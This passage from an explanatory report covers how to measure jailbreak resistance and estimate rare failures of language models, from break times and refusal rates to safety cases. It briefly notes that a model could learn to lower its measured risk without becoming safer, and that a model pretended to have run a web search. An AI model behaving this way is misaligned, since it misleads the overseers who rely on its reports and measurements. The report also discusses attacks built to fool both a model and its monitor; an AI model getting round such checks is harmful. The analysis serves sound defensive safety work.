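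A company can also reduce successful attacks by refusing more requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded versions of both models. GPT-5.6 let through 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra let through 17.1%. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company considers higher-risk face stricter limits on hacking requests. Break times could therefore differ between two people who attack the same model on the same day.

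Account bans make attacks harder without fixing the model's weaknesses. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts to get dangerous help, so an attacker who needs seven hours of trial and error might lose access before finding a jailbreak. Authorised testers probably don't face that risk, and if they don't, their times understate the effort a real attacker needs. But a criminal who finds a jailbreak can keep using it quietly instead of reporting it as testers do.

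The number of reported jailbreaks can also rise or fall with attackers' interest in a model. 0DIN expected tens of thousands of researchers to try their techniques on Fable 5 once access returned. A surge in reports after that would have been due partly to the extra attention and partly to the model's weaknesses. An obscure model can have few reported jailbreaks because few people try to break it.

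Tests of the model without its filters come closer to isolating the effect of training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of attacks seeking help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 refused 59.0%. For attacks seeking high-risk biological help, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. These gaps exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to write prompts that would beat earlier models. Astra's high scores are still good evidence that its training transfers to new attackers, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of that training.

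When a new version takes longer to break than the old one, the cause may be the model, its filters, or both. To separate these effects, one expert team could attack the old and new versions in parallel, each with its filters on and off. The public record contains no such comparison.

### Whether developers expect to finish

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that it can eliminate jailbreaks with current methods. OpenAI calls them "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model based on deep learning. It says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Hall quotes Anthropic as suspecting that perfect resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider". Both companies are judging present technology, and neither offers proof that the problem is permanent.

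The attackers who work with these companies agree. Davies said that his team had met each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it". AISI still values delay, because strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Vassilev has a similar goal, which is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

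Such a delay is hard to maintain for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that other people run. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Some researchers think that finding failures and retraining on them can't solve prompt injection without a change in how models work. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose 2026 research Willison discusses, found that models judge where text came from partly by its style. The three researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise the source itself.

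## From discovery rates to failure probability in deployment

Break times and discovery rates measure attackers' effort. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is to fail once people use it, and that depends on who sends the inputs. The developer therefore has to consider the failure rate on ordinary inputs, the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries or hours, and whether any failing input exists.

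### Three quantities that change separately

Suppose a chat filter misses some misspelled insults, which ordinary users send, and 1% of insults written in code, which only attackers send. It also passes any message containing one particular random 40-character string, which a programmer left in the filter by mistake and has forgotten.

| State of the filter | Ordinary failures per million messages | Success of an attacker with 100 tries | Does a failing input exist? |
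|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 50 | 63% | Yes |
| Most misspellings repaired | 5 | 63% | Yes |
| Coded insults work half as often | 50 | 39% | Yes |
| Both problems fully repaired | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Yes |
| String removed as well | 0 | 0 | No |

Redwood's retrained injury filter resembled the third row, because it took twice as long to break but missed as many ordinary injuries as before.

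Nobody can cause a failure if no failing input exists, so the last column can change by itself only when the other two figures are already close to zero. Removing the forgotten string helps only if somebody might have read it in the source code. Testers can prove that a failing input exists by finding one, but a language model accepts too many messages for them to prove that none exists.

### What a clean test proves

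Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never yet gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states that after n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean test, meaning one with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. A million clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, and a developer would need 30 million to lower that limit to one in ten million.

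The rule works only if each trial is an independent random draw from the inputs of interest and the checker detects every failure. If the checker detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Red-teamers break the sampling condition because they choose their inputs, learn from earlier tries and repeat themselves. If 50 people make 10,000 attempts without finding a failure, but each person only varies a single idea, those attempts may give little more information than 50 independent trials. The limit would then be 6% instead of 0.03%, and it would apply only to attackers like them.

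Retraining also restarts the count of clean trials, because the earlier trials tested a different version. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting until a test comes back clean will be misled more often than a 95% confidence level implies. If twenty successive versions all have a true failure rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test of n trials, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

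### Estimating what the next failure will look like

When a test does find failures, the number of kinds that appear only once indicates how much is still undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, is:

Chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all finds

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 40 failures of 15 kinds, with six kinds appearing only once. If we treat one of the 40 failures, chosen at random, as the next to occur, it is a new kind only if none of the other 39 shares its kind. That is true of six of the 40, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 15%.

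Dividing 6 by the 10,000 tests gives a 0.06% chance that the next conversation fails in a new way. If the developer repairs all 15 kinds completely and causes no new failures, the failure rate should fall from 0.4% to about 0.06%. Unlike the N/(e·t) limit from software reliability, this estimate doesn't require knowing how many failure regions there were at the start. But it measures only how often the undiscovered kinds occur together, so there could be one fairly common kind or thousands of very rare ones.

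*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find its flaws. Most of its methods assume that the chance of hitting each kind of behaviour stays about the same during testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that tools which learn from earlier results violate this assumption, because their chance of a discovery should rise as they go. Human attackers also learn from earlier results, so the assumption may not hold for them either.

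The way a red team records its finds can bias the estimate in either direction. If attackers keep reusing every trick that works, few tricks appear only once, and the estimate approaches zero even if many are still undiscovered. If a bounty program accepts only the first report of each trick, every trick appears once and the estimate is 100%. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests measuring the bias during testing by comparing predictions with later results. A red team could use its first hundred finds to predict how many of the next twenty will be new, then check the prediction against those twenty.

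### What scale does to a small rate

A system that handles a billion queries a day and fails on one in ten million will fail about 100 times a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) argues that tests should distinguish systems that are 99.9% reliable from those that are 99.999% reliable. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about ten. A test of 1,000 random questions would often miss this difference, because even the less reliable system has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

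*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also found that a small set of variations on school maths problems caused failures at disproportionately high rates. Failures were even more concentrated when a model answered several times and took the majority answer, because voting removes random slips and leaves errors on the inputs that the model consistently gets wrong.

Slowing attackers down also helps less when there are many of them. At 13 minutes per break, a thousand people attacking Redwood's filter would find about 4,600 breaks an hour. At 26 minutes, they would still find about 2,300. Retraining would have prevented half of the breaks, which matters if each break does separate harm, but matters much less if everyone can reuse one published break.

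### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability q, an attacker who makes B tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^B.

| Success chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Halving the chance that each try succeeds nearly halves the chance that someone with ten tries succeeds at least once, but makes almost no difference for someone with a thousand. A developer who reports a lower success rate per try should therefore also state how many tries it protects against.

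The formula is unreliable when q is an average, because real requests differ in difficulty. If half of all harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%. The formula then predicts that almost every request will succeed within 1,000 tries, but only half will. Estimating q separately for each request underestimates success instead, because a request that fails 100 times in a row gets an estimate of zero when its true chance might be one in 500.

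*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both errors by estimating how the chance of success is distributed across requests. The researchers used 100 tries per request to predict what share of 159 harmful requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. Across three kinds of attack and two models, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 when they estimated each request separately. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on the first try could therefore prioritise the wrong repair.

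The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who improve as they go. It also assumes that the requests used for the estimate resemble the ones that attackers will make.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A model that answers a harmful query safely every time in a small test may still have some chance of answering it harmfully. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query in a much larger deployment.

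Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often falls as a power law in n. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), so that the power law becomes a straight line on a plot of the score against log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that −log Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold, which is the same as taking the square root of Q(n).

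| Queries | Elicitation probability of about the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure. Even so, the forecast would be that a deployment of 100,000 queries is likely to include one that fails about one time in five or six.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts with this accuracy are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 1,000 failures a day instead of 100.

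Individually unlikely failures also add up. When each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ). If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20 (1.3 orders of magnitude).

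These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The forecasts were less accurate on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

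One cause they identify is a rare kind of input that the test set leaves out. In an experiment they built to show this, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a line to the scores of common prompts cannot show how dangerous the missing kind is.

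Retraining on found failures could make this problem worse. If it lowers the scores of the kinds of prompt testers know about but leaves an unknown kind untouched, the forecast will fall but the worst case will not. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make the forecast itself accurate. On toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model. They warn that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, so developers should check its risk with measurements not used in training.

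### Turning a search into a probability

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common during testing, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary inputs, and testers sample the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as often as they normally occur. About ten of 1,000 tests will then fail. Weighting each failure by 1/10,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

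In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often language models with one to four layers would choose a particular next word or word fragment, when the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against more than four billion random samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were better than ordinary random sampling.

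Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can produce such an estimate if testers can calculate how much more often it selects each input than ordinary use would. Testers can't do this for human red-teamers because they have no way to know how much more likely an experienced attacker is than an ordinary user to type a certain role-play prompt. They therefore can't correctly weight a failure found with that prompt.

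A search can also miss the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that search-based methods often estimate the probability of the rarest events as zero because they find no input that triggers them. The paper's alternative, which searches the model's internal activity, was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. These experiments also used very small models.

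Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to the answers of larger models. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

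Angell and colleagues also found that testing only one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Some of these may be grading errors. If an automatic judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would still be counted. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, so grading errors probably don't explain most of the increase.

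In one example, paraphrasing a request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who measures the risk of one prompt after a repair therefore learns little about the risk of its paraphrases.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. It breaks a rare event into stages. Testers might find the tenth of prompts that produce the longest replies, generate more prompts like those, and then keep the top tenth again. After four stages, they reach replies so long that only one prompt in 10,000 would produce them. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. They built the prompts from another model's vocabulary,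 so the estimates can be used to compare models but not to predict failures among real users.

### Checking forecasts against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. It then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later in real conversations with the released model.

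Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

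Overall, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming each would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict these changes from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which are much like the past failures that developers retest after retraining. Predictions from these prompts got the direction of change right only 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation on the same cases. The comparison covers at most nine kinds of disallowed content over a few releases, but it is direct evidence that a better score on old failures may be a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

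Simulation can't replace attackers, however. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use or misuse abilities that earlier models didn't have.

### What red-teaming can certify

Critics say red-teaming proves only that failures exist. Eshra and colleagues argue that automated attackers show where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are, because they deliberately favour inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton add that training against one search method generally protects only weakly against others, and that stronger worst-case guarantees will need new estimation methods.

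AISI, Vassilev and OpenAI defend a more modest use of red-teaming, which is to make breaks take more effort to find. If harm requires a motivated attacker, this prevents some of it, even if breaks always remain. Suppose, for example, that attackers find breaks at a constant rate and give up after an hour. If a break takes ten minutes on average, 99.8% of attackers succeed. If it takes seven hours, as for the harder of AISI's two models to break, only 13% do.

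That is a large benefit if each attacker works alone. But if a hundred such attackers share what they find, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the others no longer need to search. The case for making attacks harder is therefore strongest when attackers are few, keep their methods secret or risk losing their accounts, and weakest when anyone can copy a published attack. It doesn't apply to failures without an attacker, such as the false web searches in OpenAI's test.

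Both sides can accept that finding a break proves more than failing to find one. A break found in seven hours shows that seven hours of work can be enough, but a thousand hours without a break don't show that the next attacker will need more than a thousand, because that person may have a better idea.

Red-teaming could still support a statistical claim about attack success if developers counted attackers instead of attempts. Suppose a developer recruits 300 attackers at random from a defined group and gives each 40 hours to attack the finished model without sharing tricks. If all 300 fail, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of that group would succeed in 40 hours. The test would take 12,000 hours of work. It would also leave out criminals and government hackers, whom a developer can't recruit at random, and any tools that attackers acquire later.

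### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Testing alone can't support a safety case for a widely used model if a single failure would be catastrophic. To show with 95% confidence that a model answering a billion queries a day fails less than once a year on average, a developer would need to run about 1.1 trillion random trials without a failure, as many queries as the product receives in three years.

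For ordinary use, the developer could instead combine a random sample of realistic conversations with a forecast of rarer failures, and publish both before release so others can compare them with the actual rates. Outside auditors could do the same with public conversations, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues used public WildChat conversations rather than recent private ones, their average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75.

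For attacks, the case should report how success grows with the number of tries or hours spent. The attackers should be new to the project and work against the final version, and some should use attack styles absent from training. A falling discovery rate among people whose successful attacks went into the training data can't replace this test.

The model itself can be less reliable if other safeguards stop some of its failures. If a separate monitor stops 999 of every 1,000 failures, the model can fail a thousand times as often for the same overall risk, and the trials needed fall from 1.1 trillion to 1.1 billion. This holds only if the monitor stops that share of the failures that occur in deployment. An attack designed to fool both the model and the monitor could get through far more often, so red teams need to test the two together.

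The speed of repair matters too. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak once a month and the developer takes three days to detect and block it, the product is open to attack about 10% of the time. Cutting the delay to three hours reduces that to about 0.4% at the same discovery rate. But even a few hours is too slow if one harmful answer can cause a catastrophe. In that case, the developer would need evidence that a successful attack can't cause the harm, for example because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or can't access the systems it would have to control.
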